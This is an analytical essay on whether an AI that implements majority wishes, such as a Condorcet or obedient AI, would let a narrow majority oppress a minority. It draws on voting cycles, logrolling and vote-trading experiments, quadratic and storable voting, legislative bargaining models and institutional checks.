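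There is some evidence that cross-cutting divisions keep societies peaceful. Political scientists who analysed data from more than 100 countries found that civil wars were on average nearly twelve times less likely to start where ethnicity cut across class, region and religion. They argue that rebel leaders have more trouble recruiting in such places because fewer people identify with an ethnic cause, and members of an ethnic group find it harder to communicate with and put pressure on each other.

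The difference is striking, but the countries compared also differ in many other ways. The outcome measured is the start of a civil war, which can be absent because a minority is content or because it is too weak to fight. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how much cross-cutting divisions reduce oppression. Still, the explanation should apply to majorities as well as to rebels, since the leaders of an ethnic majority also need followers who identify with their cause.

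### What an AI would do with a cycle

In a majority cycle there is no Condorcet winner, so what a Condorcet AI does depends on the tie-breaking rule its designers gave it. Knowing more about what people want doesn't remove this problem. Riker imagined an observer called Zeus, who knew every voter's true tastes but still could not predict the group's choice without knowing the method for combining them. An AI that had perfectly extrapolated everyone's wishes would also need a method for combining them.

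Suppose such an AI had to choose among the three divisions of 100 units. If it took the first option on a list, the order of the list would determine which group got 60 units and which got nothing. If it chose by an equal lottery instead, each group would have an equal chance of getting 60, 40 or 0 units, for an expected share of 33⅓. A maximal lottery would give the same chances, since each division beats one rival and loses to the other by the same margin.

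A lottery that gives each group a third on average is much worse than a guaranteed third if getting nothing means ruin, because every division it could pick leaves one group with 0. In ordinary politics that group could start bidding for a partner the next day, which is the protection Miller had in mind. If a sovereign AI drew lots once and carried out the result forever, the outcome would still have the arbitrariness that bothered Riker, and the losing group would no longer have a second chance. Groups that dislike risk would all prefer an equal split to the lottery, even though an equal split loses a majority vote to (50, 50, 0).

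So under a Condorcet AI, cycles would protect a minority from certain defeat, but it could still suffer a disaster. How much this protection helps depends on whether majorities would be more or less solid than they are now when the choice is about the whole future. Nobody has direct evidence about this, and the arguments on both sides are conjecture.

One reason to expect weaker majorities is that a plan for the whole future has to settle everything, including how the winners share what they win. If each of the 51 wants a bigger share of something scarce, they don't have the same first choice. Because the AI compares all possible plans, the options would already include one that rewards two of the 51 for siding with the 49, and that plan would beat the one the 51 had in common. The 49 would not need to find two defectors and persuade them to trust an offer. Legislatures usually take one question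 at a time, which helps to control cycles, but a choice among whole plans would not have that restriction.

But majorities might also become harder to break up. Bidding for defectors works only while they want something more, so the minority might have nothing to tempt them with if a powerful AI could give everybody in the majority all the wealth and comfort they could use. People might also come to see the choice as a contest over one thing that cannot be shared, such as whose religion will govern the future, and stay united as unionists did. Madison hoped that members of an oppressive majority in a large country would find it hard to discover their strength and act together, but they would not need to do either if an AI worked out what they wanted and carried it out for them.

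A final choice also takes away a reason for losers to accept the result. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* describes Adam Przeworski's view that democracy works when the rules are predictable and future results are not, because today's losers may win tomorrow. If there is only one vote, people who expect to lose have a strong reason to break up the majority beforehand or to stop the vote. Their efforts could make a coalition harder to hold together before the AI is launched, but would not help anyone afterwards.

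It is just as hard to say what extrapolation would do. The nearest evidence concerns discussion among real people. The political theorist David Miller (1992) argues that open discussion tends to make preferences "single-peaked", meaning that the options can be put in an order, such as left to right, in which each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favourite in either direction. If extrapolation did the same, cycles would become less common and a Condorcet AI would find a winner more often.

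That winner would be the median person's favourite. It would be a plan to hurt 49% of humanity only if the median person liked that plan best, and agreeing about how to order the options doesn't make this more likely. So even if extrapolation worked like a long and honest discussion, fewer cycles would not by themselves mean more solid majorities of the kind Cederborg fears. It is unknown whether extrapolation would work like that, since an AI would be predicting where each person's thinking leads, and people who think separately may not even end up agreeing about what the question is.

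## Logrolling and how a minority trades for what it cannot win

Cederborg's second premise is that the majority needs nothing the minority could withhold or trade. This is seldom true in a legislature, because even people who keep losing have votes to offer. In logrolling, one group supports another on a question it cares little about in return for support on one it cares about more. The word was neutral when it described neighbours helping one another clear land, but it became an insult once Americans applied it to votes, as Riker and Brams (1973) point out in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*. Arthur Bentley, an early political scientist, defended the practice in 1908. He thought legislatures had never worked any other way and that interests would fight if they could not trade.

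### Two bills and three groups

Suppose farmers, fishers and miners have one vote each, and there are two bills, one for an irrigation scheme and one for a harbour. The table shows what each group gains or loses if a bill passes.

| | Farmers | Fishers | Miners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation passes | +6 | −2 | −2 |
| Harbour passes | −2 | +6 | −2 |
| Both pass | +4 | +4 | −4 |

If each group votes for its own interest on each bill, both bills fail by 2 to 1. But the farmers and fishers can agree to support each other's bill. Both bills then pass and the two groups gain 4 each. The miners, who had no part in the deal, lose 4.

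No trade over two bills could please all three groups, because each bill has only one supporter. A third bill makes such a trade possible. Suppose a railway is worth 6 to the miners and −2 to each of the others. If all three groups agree to pass all three bills, each ends up with 6 − 2 − 2 = 2, compared with 0 if every bill fails. The agreement is fragile, though, since the farmers and fishers would get 4 each if they passed only their own two bills.

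Riker and Brams showed that trading can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose the 6s in the table are 3s. The farmers and fishers still gain from a deal, but only 1 each, while the miners still lose 4. Now suppose each pair of groups has two such bills to trade over, making six in all. The farmers gain 1 from their deal with the fishers and 1 from their deal with the miners, but lose 4 from the deal between the fishers and miners. They end up 2 worse off than if nobody had traded, and so do the other groups. If the farmers alone refused to trade, they would lose 4 instead of 2.

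Riker and Brams partly wanted to explain what the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had found in American tariff law, where Congress meant to protect a few deserving industries but protected so many that the policy stopped making sense. Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading probably does good but systematic trading may not. In a reply, Uslaner and Davis (1975) found that the paradox of vote trading can arise even when every decision needs unanimous consent.

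The groups in this example could solve their problem by meeting and canceling all three deals. Casella and Palfrey (2018) prove a general version of this in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*. If any set of voters can make a deal, including all of them together, trading cannot settle on a result when another result would be better for everyone. The paradox therefore depends on limits on who can deal with whom, such as when people trade only in pairs.

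### The case for logrolling and the cycle beneath it

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known case for logrolling in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). As Nicholas Miller summarises it in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* (1977), they treated a vote as an economic good that its owner should be able to trade. An ordinary vote counts the farmers' 6 and the miners' 2 equally. When the farmers give up something on the harbour to get irrigation, they show that irrigation matters more to them. Buchanan and Tullock thought trading would generally produce a better result for society than not trading, though not the best possible one. Tullock also expected majority cycles to disappear wherever logrolling was normal.

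Peter Bernholz came close to proving the reverse in 1973. He considered two yes-or-no questions and assumed that nobody's view on one depends on the result of the other. If a majority can gain by logrolling in these conditions, majority preferences must contain a cycle. The table above shows why:

- Passing both bills beats passing neither, because the farmers and fishers gain.
- Passing only the harbour beats passing both, because the fishers get 6 instead of 4 and the miners lose 2 instead of 4.
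- Passing neither beats passing only the harbour, because the farmers and miners avoid a loss.

The miners can therefore respond to the deal that hurt them by offering to keep the harbour if the fishers drop irrigation. The fishers would do better by accepting than by keeping their word to the farmers. A minority that protects itself through logrolling has the same problem as the farmers, since its partners may later get a better offer.

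Some trades do not depend on a cycle. Miller showed that vote trading and cycles are linked only when the deal benefits a majority, contrary to the claim in Koehler's *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* (1975) that they always occur together. In a group of five or more, two people with the deciding votes can make a trade that benefits fewer than half of the members, even when there is a Condorcet winner. Casella and Palfrey prove that with more than two bills and more than three voters, a series of trades can settle on a result that is not the Condorcet winner. Trades like these matter most to a minority, because they can protect something it cares about without requiring a majority to prefer the final result.

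### Buying two votes out of 51

In the running example, the 49 in the minority have 4,900 units at stake and need only two defectors to defeat the policy. Suppose two members of the majority want a bridge that is worth 10 to each of them and costs everyone else 0.5. On its own, the bridge would lose by 98 to 2. But the 49 can offer to vote for it if the two vote against the policy. The bridge then passes by 51 to 49, and the policy fails by the same margin. The two get 10 each instead of 1, and each member of the minority loses 0.5 instead of 100.

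The rest of the majority could reply by offering to support the bridge themselves if the two stay loyal, which would give each of the two 11 units. The minority would then have to offer something better, such as a bigger bridge. It could keep raising its offer for much longer, since the other 49 members of the majority have only 49 units at stake. If the minority could pay in money, it could even give every member of the majority 2 units to drop the policy. This would cost 102 units, or about 2.08 for each person who would otherwise lose 100.

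A solid majority of 51 does not need the minority's votes, because its members don't disagree over projects such as a bridge and can already pass anything they want. But the minority can sometimes pay the whole majority to give up a policy. If the policy is worth 1 to each of the 51, and they want money but cannot simply take it, all of them would be better off accepting 2 each than imposing the policy.

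In *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders*, Casella, Palfrey and Turban (2012) tested what happens when people can trade votes for money. A majority with three votes and a minority with two disagreed over a single decision. In some sessions, each side had one leader who did all its trading. In others, all five people traded for themselves. Participants knew which side everyone was on but not how much anyone else cared about winning.

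When leaders traded, the minority won less often than would have maximized the total payoff. The majority's leader effectively owns the decision and has a reason to ask for more than it is worth to the majority, so some deals that would help both sides never happen. In the theoretical model, a sale takes place only if the decision is worth at least twice as much to the minority as to the majority. The running example meets this condition, since the decision is worth about 96 times as much to the minority.

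When individuals traded for themselves, the minority won too often. In theory, this happens because the outcome depends on a contest between the person who cares most on each side, regardless of how many others are on that side. Total payoffs were higher than under ordinary majority voting in every session with leaders of unequal groups, and lower in every session of the open market. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) has a more extreme theoretical result, in which any trade ends with one person holding enough votes to dictate the decision.

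So a united majority may be a better trading partner than a loose one, provided it wants something the minority has. Trading was easier in the experiment than it would be in politics, because one person represented each side and had no followers to satisfy.

### What people do when they can trade votes

Legislators mostly trade votes for other votes, not for money. In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2017) studied such trades in an experiment with 85 Columbia University students. The students formed committees of five, which faced either two or three yes-or-no questions. Each student started with one vote on each question and could see how many points every member would earn from each result. For two or three minutes, with extra time after each trade, they could offer a vote on one question for a vote on another. Trades could be reversed only if both sides agreed. When trading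 ended, the computer cast each vote in its current owner's interest.

The students traded a great deal, and 96% of groups made at least one exchange. They tended to stop when no pair could gain from another trade, which was true of 76% of the final results with two questions and 64% with three. But only 17% to 26% of trades immediately benefited both partners. Many trades changed no result, perhaps because students were collecting extra votes on the questions they cared about to protect themselves against later deals.

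Later trades by other people often undid the partners' gains. With three questions, 12% to 14% of trades left both partners worse off at the end than just before they traded, while only 4% to 6% left both better off. The most common final result was the same as if no one had traded, and the students did not improve with practice. Real legislators have more experience and more time, but they have to guess what their colleagues want and whether those colleagues will keep their promises.

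Ninety older experiments tested Riker and Brams's paradox more directly. In *Vote Trading* (1980), McKelvey and Ordeshook let groups of three or five people bargain, sometimes with binding commitments. In nine of eighteen trials with binding commitments, the participants' trades first led to a result that was worse for everyone than another available result. In five of these nine, they later found a better one. When promises were not binding, the experiments gave little support to the paradox.

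A more recent theoretical paper, Jones's *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (2024), models voters who trade without knowing their partners' preferences. It finds that trades typically, but not always, lower the welfare of the whole group.

Evidence from real legislatures is thin, partly because members do not publicize votes they cast against their constituents' interests. Casella and Palfrey describe work by Thomas Stratmann, who looked for such votes in the United States Congress and attributed a substantial fraction of them to trading. His finding supports the common belief that logrolling happens, but it does not show whether persistent minorities benefit. A group needs something to offer before it can join a deal, and the miners in the first example were harmed by one.

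### Voting rules that let intensity count

Some voting rules let people put more weight on what matters to them without finding someone to trade with. Storable votes, which Alessandra Casella proposed, give each person a stock of votes to divide among several decisions. Suppose there are three decisions and everybody has three votes. If the 49 put all their votes on the decision that threatens them, they have 147 votes there. If the 51 spread theirs evenly, they have only 51 votes on each decision, so the minority wins the decision it cares about and loses the other two.

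The majority can prevent this if it knows what the minority will do. It has 153 votes, so it can put 148 on the dangerous decision, win it by one vote, and use the remaining five to win the other two, where the minority has spent nothing. The 49 must therefore hide how they will vote, or hope that the majority's members care more about other things and do not coordinate. Whoever sets the agenda can also weaken the minority by adding decisions that force it to spread its votes.

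The best way to use storable votes is hard to work out, and Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) ran a laboratory experiment to test whether this difficulty would make them ineffective in practice. Participants did not calculate their strategies perfectly, but they generally spent more votes on decisions that mattered more to them. This was enough to bring total payoffs close to the level the theory predicted.

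Quadratic voting, which Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl analysed, lets people buy any number of votes, with *v* votes costing *v*² units. One vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so someone who already has *v* votes pays about 2*v* for another. People keep buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to them, so someone who cares 100 times as much buys about 100 times as many votes. If everyone in the running example thinks an extra vote has the same chance of changing the result, the minority outvotes the majority by about 4,900 to 51.

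This calculation assumes that people buy votes independently. One person pays 100 units for ten votes, but ten people who buy one each pay 10 in total, so a well-organised group can get votes cheaply. If people pay with real money, the rich can also buy more votes than poorer people who care just as much.

Giving everyone the same budget of tokens removes the advantage of wealth, but tokens measure only how much people care about one question compared with the others. Somebody who faces ruin on every question gets no more influence than somebody with mild opinions about all of them. Whether people spend tokens or money, the system also gives extra weight to those who badly want to hurt others.

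Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used a token version of quadratic voting in 2019 to rank bills that were competing for money. This showed that legislators can use the system, but not that it improved their decisions. Casella and Luis Sanchez compared quadratic voting with storable votes, using surveys of Californians about four propositions prepared for the 2016 ballot. In their simulations, both rules let minorities win more often than majority voting did and raised average welfare. Quadratic voting raised average welfare more, but it also produced more cases in which the minority won and total welfare fell. The simulations relied on people's own reports of how much they cared, in a survey that could not change the law.

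### An AI as broker

An AI could remove some of the obstacles that stopped the students. Twenty yes-or-no bills have 1,048,576 possible combinations of results, far too many for people to compare while negotiating. A capable AI could search them for packages that protect a minority while leaving everyone else little worse off, and could bring everyone into one agreement rather than separate trades between pairs. It could also hold both sides' votes and cast them together, so that neither side could get the other's votes and then break its promise.

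If the AI knew how much each side cared, it could also find deals that party leaders miss because they hide what they would accept. It would then matter a lot who controls the AI. If the majority's AI adviser could read the minority's preferences, the majority might learn the most that the minority would concede and demand nearly all of it. The adviser would also ruin the minority's best strategy under storable votes, which depends on surprise.

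Binding promises could stop the fishers from deserting the farmers, but they could also stop two members of a majority from deserting the rest. Before any offers arrived, the 51 might bind themselves to make no separate deals with the 49. This could turn a loose majority into something like a solid one, though members who expected a good offer would have a reason not to sign.

More foresight would not necessarily make bargaining orderly. Casella and Palfrey show that when voters anticipate the trades that will follow their own, there may be no stable set of vote holdings. In McKelvey and Ordeshook's experiments, binding commitments led groups into bad deals. An AI broker would do the most good if it showed everyone the final combined result of all the deals and let the whole group cancel them.

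### What the majority cannot simply take

A broker is useful only if both sides have something to exchange. Suppose the 49 offer the 51 the 102 units of money in return for dropping the policy. In a society that protects property, the majority should accept. Under full implementation, the majority could vote to take the money and impose the policy as well, gaining 153 units instead of 102. The minority can no longer bargain with its wealth, because the majority can take it without giving anything in return.

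The same applies to land, machines and anything else that an AI could seize without effort or loss. Labour and the threat to stop working might also lose their value if machines could do the work. The majority could even vote to abolish the minority's votes on later questions. These assets help a minority to bargain only if some rule or power that the majority cannot override protects them.

The minority can still trade whatever the majority wants from it and cannot get by force. The clearest case is willing cooperation. A majority might want members of the minority as friends, colleagues, audiences or fellow citizens, and might care whether they took part freely. It might also want their sincere approval, which an AI could not get by forcing them to applaud.

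Such goods could sway the majority when its motive is weak. Each of the 51 gains only 1 from the policy, so anyone who values the minority's goodwill at more than 1 would rather go without the policy. The minority would not have to bluff, since people facing a loss of 100 would withdraw their goodwill anyway. But this protects only people whose goodwill the majority wants. Members of a despised group may have nothing to offer, and a majority that enjoys domination may prefer their resentment.

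An AI might also weaken this last source of bargaining power by providing artificial companions or persuading the minority to welcome the way it is treated. This would satisfy the majority only if its members want a pleasant experience rather than a relationship with people who are free to refuse. Nobody knows how many people would still want such a relationship once the pleasant experience was easy to get.

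### One vote on everything

Logrolling needs at least two decisions, so that one side can give way on the first and get what it wants on the second. A sovereign AI that chose a plan for the whole future in one vote would leave no second decision. Any compromise across issues would have to be part of a plan already on the ballot.

A compromise could still hold if most people preferred it, but not if it benefited fewer than half of them. Casella and Palfrey show that when questions are yes-or-no and people's views on each do not depend on the others, the only possible Condorcet winner is the package in which each question is decided the way its majority wants. If the minority wins a question in some package, most people prefer the package that reverses only that result, so the original cannot be a Condorcet winner.

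When there is a Condorcet winner, a Condorcet AI facing questions of this kind would therefore choose what people would have got without trading. A group outnumbered on every question would then lose all of them, however little the others cared. If a majority preferred some logrolled package to that result, Bernholz's cycle would appear and the AI's tie-breaking rule would determine what the group got.

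Storable votes and quadratic voting with tokens would not help the minority in a single vote between two plans. People would have nothing else to spend their budgets on, so they would spend everything on that vote, and the 51 would beat the 49 again. Paying for votes with money would preserve differences in how strongly people feel, but only if they expected money to be worth something afterwards.

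An obedient AI that carried out one decision at a time would leave more room for trading, because members could still return a favour with a later vote. A solid majority would not need the minority's votes and could abolish them in its first decision. In a looser majority, members who thought they might later want the minority's support would have a reason to oppose abolishing its votes.

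## Compromise and why winners stop short of their full programme

A majority that needs nothing from the minority may still leave it alone. Cederborg's third premise excludes this by supposing that the 51 have no other reason to hold back, but winners in ordinary politics often do. They may expect to lose a later vote, they may need support from outside their own ranks to pass anything, or enough of them may think it unfair to take everything. (Fear of revolt can restrain them too, but that is a cost of enforcement.)

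### What winners take when they can take everything

The model in David Baron and John Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989) leaves out all these reasons and gives a useful baseline. In it, a group divides a sum of money by majority vote. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and everyone votes on it. If more than half accept, the game ends. Otherwise a proposer is again chosen at random, and the money may lose some of its value because of the delay.

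Suppose five people are dividing 100 units and delay costs nothing. If a proposal fails, everyone has the same prospects as before, so each can expect 20 units on average and will accept an offer of 20. The proposer needs only two other votes. She therefore offers 20 each to two people, keeps 60 and gives the other two nothing. In general the proposer keeps a share of

1 − (δ/n) × (n − 1)/2

where n is the number of members, which must be odd, and δ is the fraction of the money's value that survives a round of delay. The price of one vote is δ/n, and the proposer has to buy (n − 1)/2 of them. In a group of 101 with no cost of delay, she would keep just over half of the money and 50 people would get nothing.

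The 50 lose everything because the first division to pass is final, so they cannot tempt the winners away with a better offer, as the losers could in the three-group example. This happens even though nobody in the model is malicious and no solid majority exists beforehand.

*The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2020) pooled data from laboratory experiments on the model that were published up to 2018. In 62% of proposals, only a bare majority was offered a real share. Each of the other members was offered less than 5% of the money, which is counted as exclusion in the paper. Many of the remaining proposals offered everyone something, and groups rarely rejected those.

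Proposers asked for less than the model predicts. When delay cost nothing and members could not send messages, experienced proposers asked for 52% of the total in groups of three, where the model predicts 67%, and 40% in groups of five, where it predicts 60%. Much of what they gave up went to the people whose votes they needed. Breitmoser and Tan (2017), in *Why should majority voting be unfair?*, call the results of such bargaining equitable in practice, but that description seems to fit how winners treat each other better than how they treat outsiders.

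Discussion did not help the people left out either. When members could send messages, proposals that included only a bare majority became about 33 percentage points more likely in groups of three and 18 points more likely in groups of five. Some voters used the messages to ask the proposer to leave others out. But the people left out lost only a share of a small windfall, and voters might be more hesitant if exclusion would ruin someone.

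### The fear of losing the next vote

Alternation in power, in which parties take turns governing, gives today's winners a reason to hold back. Suppose that two groups hold a vote every term. The winners can carry out their full programme, which gives each winner a payoff of 1 and each loser a payoff of -100, or they can hold back, which gives everyone 0. Each group holds back when it wins, but if either ever carries out its full programme, both do so whenever they win from then on.

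Let p be the chance that today's winners lose any given later vote, and let each term count 90% as much as the one before. All the future terms together then count nine times as much as the present one. If the winners carry out their full programme now, each of them can expect

1 + 9 × [(1 − p) × 1 − p × 100] = 10 − 909p.

Holding back gives them 0, so it is the better choice when p is above 10/909, or about 1.1%. If defeat means a loss of only 4 instead of 100, the expression becomes 10 − 45p, and holding back is better only when p is above about 22%. In this model, the fear of losing later therefore restrains winners most when the possible harm is greatest, provided the other side could do the same harm in return.

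The prospect of losing power later does not protect a persistent minority, because the majority's chance of losing is then zero or close to it. Ulster unionists were not at risk of losing an election, so no nationalist government was going to retaliate for what they did. Even when the chance of losing is high, restraint depends on trust. If each group expects the other to carry out its full programme whatever happens, neither gains by holding back alone.

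Winners can also use their victory to make sure they never lose again. Levitsky and Ziblatt's *When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025) gives the example of Juan Perón, who won Argentina's presidency fairly in 1946, along with 109 of the 158 seats in Congress. His supporters there impeached three of the five Supreme Court justices and later made it a crime to "disrespect" the government. By the 1951 election, the opposition no longer had a fair chance. In the model, p falls towards zero just when the winners stop holding back, which removes the threat that was supposed to restrain them. Alternation therefore protects a minority only if something else keeps the next election fair.

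There is less evidence for this kind of restraint than the logic might suggest. In 2022, without Republican support, the Democrats in the United States Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which included tax credits for clean energy. Three years later the Republicans, also acting alone, passed a law that cut or phased out many of the credits. Curry and Lee (2026), in *Congress as Problem Solver*, use this case to show that laws passed by one party are easy to reverse. But both parties knew that they would probably lose power some day, and the prospect of reversal did not deter them.

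The bargaining experiments give clearer evidence that people retaliate. After a proposal had failed in a group of three, the other two members offered the failed proposer 17% of the money on average, about half of what they offered each other. In the published version of *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, Baranski and Morton (2021) suggest that proposers who expect this may ask for less. That might explain some of the gap between theory and practice, although the threat of retaliation deters only demands that are likely to fail.

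### Institutions that require wider agreement

Even a majority with no fear of the future may be unable to act alone. Where a legislature has two chambers, a bill has to pass both, and voters often choose them in different ways or at different times. Courts can strike down a law that violates the constitution. In a coalition government, a party that finds a measure intolerable can threaten to leave and bring the government down.

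The United States has most of these obstacles, apart from coalition cabinets. Curry and Lee listed 312 priorities of majority parties in Congress between 1985 and 2024, drawing on leaders' opening speeches and the bill numbers reserved for the leadership. The parties enacted laws on 152 of these priorities, slightly less than half. In 54% of these successes, the majority began with a partisan proposal, then backed down on contentious parts to win votes from the other party. In 33%, it sought broad support from the start. It passed what it wanted over strong opposition, without significant concessions, in only 14%.

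That 14% is about 21 laws, or 7% of everything the majorities set out to do. The University of Maryland reported an earlier, apparently stricter count, in which only 10 of 254 priorities were clear successes without the other party's support. Of the successful bills, 78% won over at least half of the opposition party in at least one chamber.

Compromise often meant leaving things out. To pass the pandemic relief package of December 2020, Democrats dropped their demand for new aid to state and local governments, and Republicans dropped theirs for protecting businesses and universities from pandemic lawsuits. The final package contained $900 billion of measures that both sides could accept.

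Rules that require wider agreement probably explain part of this pattern. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Curry and Lee list seven cases since 2009 in which a party won a clear victory on a party-line vote. In all seven, the party controlled the presidency and both chambers, and in six it used special procedures that avoid the 60-vote requirement. In the other case, the Democrats had 59 senators and needed only a few Republicans. This suggests that majorities were often willing to act alone when the 60-vote requirement did not apply. But Curry and Lee did not test what Congress would do without the filibuster, and parties also back down because their own members disagree.

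The opposition party in Congress is also not much like a persistent minority, because it represents nearly half of the voters and often returns to power within a few years. A bill can have broad support from both parties and still harm a small group that neither party needs.

Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that a majority should not be able to override individual rights, such as free speech and equality before the law, or the democratic process itself. But they think it should be able to win elections and pass ordinary laws. In their view, checks that interfere with either of these subvert democracy by giving some minorities an unfair advantage.

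In Thailand in 2023, an alliance of eight parties had 312 of the 500 elected seats in parliament, but its candidate for prime minister lost because 250 senators chosen by the military also voted. In Chile's first elected Senate after Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, the centre-left had a majority of 22 to 17 among elected members, but nine senators appointed by the outgoing regime put it in the minority. Such arrangements are evidence that rulers do think about losing power later, but these rulers insured themselves against it by restricting what their successors could do.

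The political scientist Barry Weingast defends a wider range of checks. He argues that a majority with too much freedom may threaten the vital interests of powerful groups, giving them a reason to overthrow democracy. In Chile, landowners who feared for their property under Salvador Allende's elected socialist government supported the 1973 coup. On this view, even an unfair protection can be worth having if it keeps powerful losers from turning against democracy.

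Levitsky and Ziblatt reply that Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden are among the most majoritarian democracies in the world and also among the freest and most stable. Each has a single elected chamber, and four of the five abolished an upper house. This is good evidence that a democracy can survive without a second chamber or a filibuster, but not that it can do without checks, since these countries kept independent courts, constitutional rights and proportional representation, which usually leads to coalition governments. Their generous welfare states also mean that losing an election is seldom a disaster.

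Levitsky and Ziblatt's distinction seems more useful for preventing tyranny than a general preference for strong or weak checks. Weingast's argument favours groups strong enough to bring down a government, and the minorities most at risk of tyranny are usually not that strong. But the distinction is hard to apply, because judges who can protect a minority's rights can also decide that an employer's interests are rights. Early in the twentieth century, the US Supreme Court struck down laws on child labour and working hours, which Levitsky and Ziblatt consider an excessive use of judicial power.

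### Fairness within the majority

Some winners hold back only because they think they should. Sauermann and Kaiser (2010), in *Taking Others into Account*, tested this with 120 students in Cologne, who made 480 decisions in anonymous committees of five. Each committee chose one of eight options, which needed three votes to pass. A table showed how many points each member would get from each option, and points were worth money. Every table had one option that purely selfish voters would settle on, because no majority could gain by switching to another.

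The committees chose that option 69% of the time. In some tables all of them chose it and in others none did, and the best explanation that Sauermann and Kaiser found was a mixture of self-interest and a concern for fairness. In their model, people value an option at the number of points they get minus

b × (own share of the total − 1/n)²

where n is the number of people and b measures how much they care about getting a fair share. Take someone choosing between 54 and 32 of the 100 points in a committee of five. If b is 0, she prefers 54. If b is 250, the 54 points are worth only 25.1 to her, because her share is so far above a fifth, while the 32 points are worth 28.4. She therefore votes for the smaller amount.

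This kind of fairness would do little for a minority. The formula compares a person's own share with the average and leaves out how the rest is divided among the others. Somebody who gets exactly 20 of the 100 points has no complaint even if one other person gets 80 and three get nothing. The committees did not look for consensus either, since 88% of their decisions passed with the minimum of three votes.

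People are more willing to be fair when it costs them little. Sauermann and Kaiser describe an experiment by Eavey and Miller (1984) in which committees of three could choose an option that paid each member $12.20 instead of one that paid $19.60 to one member and $2.65 to another. The third member gave up only 25 cents under the equal option, and eight of ten committees chose it. In a similar experiment by Isaac and Plott (1978), the fair option cost one member $7, and only five of twelve committees departed from the selfish result.

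Voters who care about fairness must also be numerous enough to tip the vote, as Höchtl, Sausgruber and Tyran (2011) point out in *Inequality Aversion and Voting on Redistribution*. In the running example, it is enough for two of the 51 to switch sides, but a majority of 70 could lose 19 members this way and still win.

Voting may itself make people less generous. Nautilus' *Envy at the Ballot Box* describes a Swedish experiment in which participants could let a stranger have more money than they got, at no cost to themselves. 57% refused when deciding alone, and 68% refused when voting in a group. The refusal rate was about midway between these figures when people knew that one random member of the group would decide for everyone. According to AlphaGalileo's *Envy influences the way we vote* (2026), the researchers think that sharing responsibility makes it easier to act on envy. Refusing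 someone a bonus is much milder than ruining them, but it is worrying that a majority would do it for no gain.

The voting rule also matters. *Voting for Compromises* reports three experiments with 5,820 people in which plurality voting, where each person names one option and the most popular wins, often led to selfish results. Approval voting, which lets people support as many options as they like, and the Borda count favoured fair or efficient results more than plurality voting did. Since the Borda count does not always pick the Condorcet winner, some of this benefit might disappear under a rule that does.

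### What an AI would leave of these restraints

If a sovereign AI carries out one decision forever, the winners have no later vote to fear. Future terms then have no weight in the repeated game, so the full programme is worth 1 to each winner whatever the value of p, and they gain nothing by holding back. If an obedient AI took new instructions after each election, winners would still have reason to fear losing, but only if they could not order it to cancel the next election. Perón needed cooperative legislators, judges and police to weaken his opponents, and an AI that could fully carry out decisions would remove the need for some of these people.

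Uncertainty might still help before the AI starts. Suppose someone in the running example has a chance q of being among the 49. The policy is worth (1 − q) − 100q to them, which is negative if q is above about 1%. If the AI was going to act on people's extrapolated wishes, they would have trouble being 99% sure of being in the majority, since nobody can check in advance what billions of people would want after further thought. They would therefore have a selfish reason to insist on protections for minorities before launching it, unless they were confident that reflection would prove them right.

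Institutional checks bind an AI only if its designers build them into the rules it follows. An obedient AI that acted only on laws passed by an existing legislature would still be limited by the second chamber and the filibuster, because those checks apply before a bill becomes law. A court that ruled against a law afterwards could stop the AI only if it had been instructed to obey courts. A Condorcet AI would bypass these checks by comparing plans according to people's wishes. Its designers could add vetoes or supermajority requirements, but it would then no longer be a pure Condorcet AI.

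Levitsky and Ziblatt's objection would be more serious for checks of this kind. The House of Lords lost its veto over legislation in 1911, and Norway gradually removed its unfair checks over about a century. But if designers gave a privileged minority a veto inside a sovereign AI's fixed goal, later majorities might have no way to remove it.

Winners can treat losers fairly because they care about them, even without a future election or an institution to give them another reason. That concern is part of what the winners want, so an AI that follows their wishes will take it into account. In the running example, suppose that each member of the majority counts a unit gained or lost by someone else as a fraction w of a unit of their own. The policy is then worth 1 + w × (50 − 4,900) to each of them, because 50 other winners gain 1 each and the 49 losers lose 4,900 between them. This is negative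 once w is above 1/4,850, so a member who cared about a stranger even a four-thousandth as much as about themselves would vote against the policy.

A rich future could also let majorities be fair while giving up little, and fair options did well in the committee experiments when they required little sacrifice. But the calculation assumes goodwill towards the people who lose. It fails if members of the majority care only about their own fair share, and it reverses if they dislike the minority, since w is then negative and the losses count in the policy's favour.

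### Whether a reflective majority would be harmless

The best hope for the minority may be that an informed and reflective majority would not want to harm anyone. Much persecution relies on false beliefs, such as that a group is dangerous or that its members suffer less than other people. An AI that worked out what people would want if they were better informed would correct these mistakes. It would also consider how people would feel if they fully understood what the victims would suffer, which voters can usually avoid thinking about. In Cederborg's example, the wish to hurt the minority is weak, so a little sympathy would outweigh it.

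This reply requires only a small share of a narrow majority to change their minds, not everybody to become kind. If 51% of eight billion people supported a cruel plan and the rest supported a peaceful one, the peaceful plan would win once slightly more than 80 million of the cruel plan's supporters, about 2%, switched to it.

It assumes that cruelty comes mostly from ignorance or thoughtlessness rather than from values that would survive reflection. Someone who knows exactly how much a punishment hurts may want it for that reason. The bargaining experiments give a mild reason to doubt this assumption, because people excluded others more often once they had experience and could talk to each other. But they were working out how to get more money, not asking what they owed one another, so the results are weak evidence about moral reflection.

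The reply also assumes that people who mean well would agree about what counts as harm. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on whether the Muslims may build a mosque. Many of the Catholics believe the mosque belongs to a false religion that sends people to hell. They could vote against it without ill will, and might even think they were rescuing their neighbours. Learning more about how much the mosque means to the Muslims would not settle the dispute, which is about what is good for them. Masley doubts that deliberation would resolve such disagreements, and worries about any politics that expects the majority to discover the right values and then impose them on everyone.

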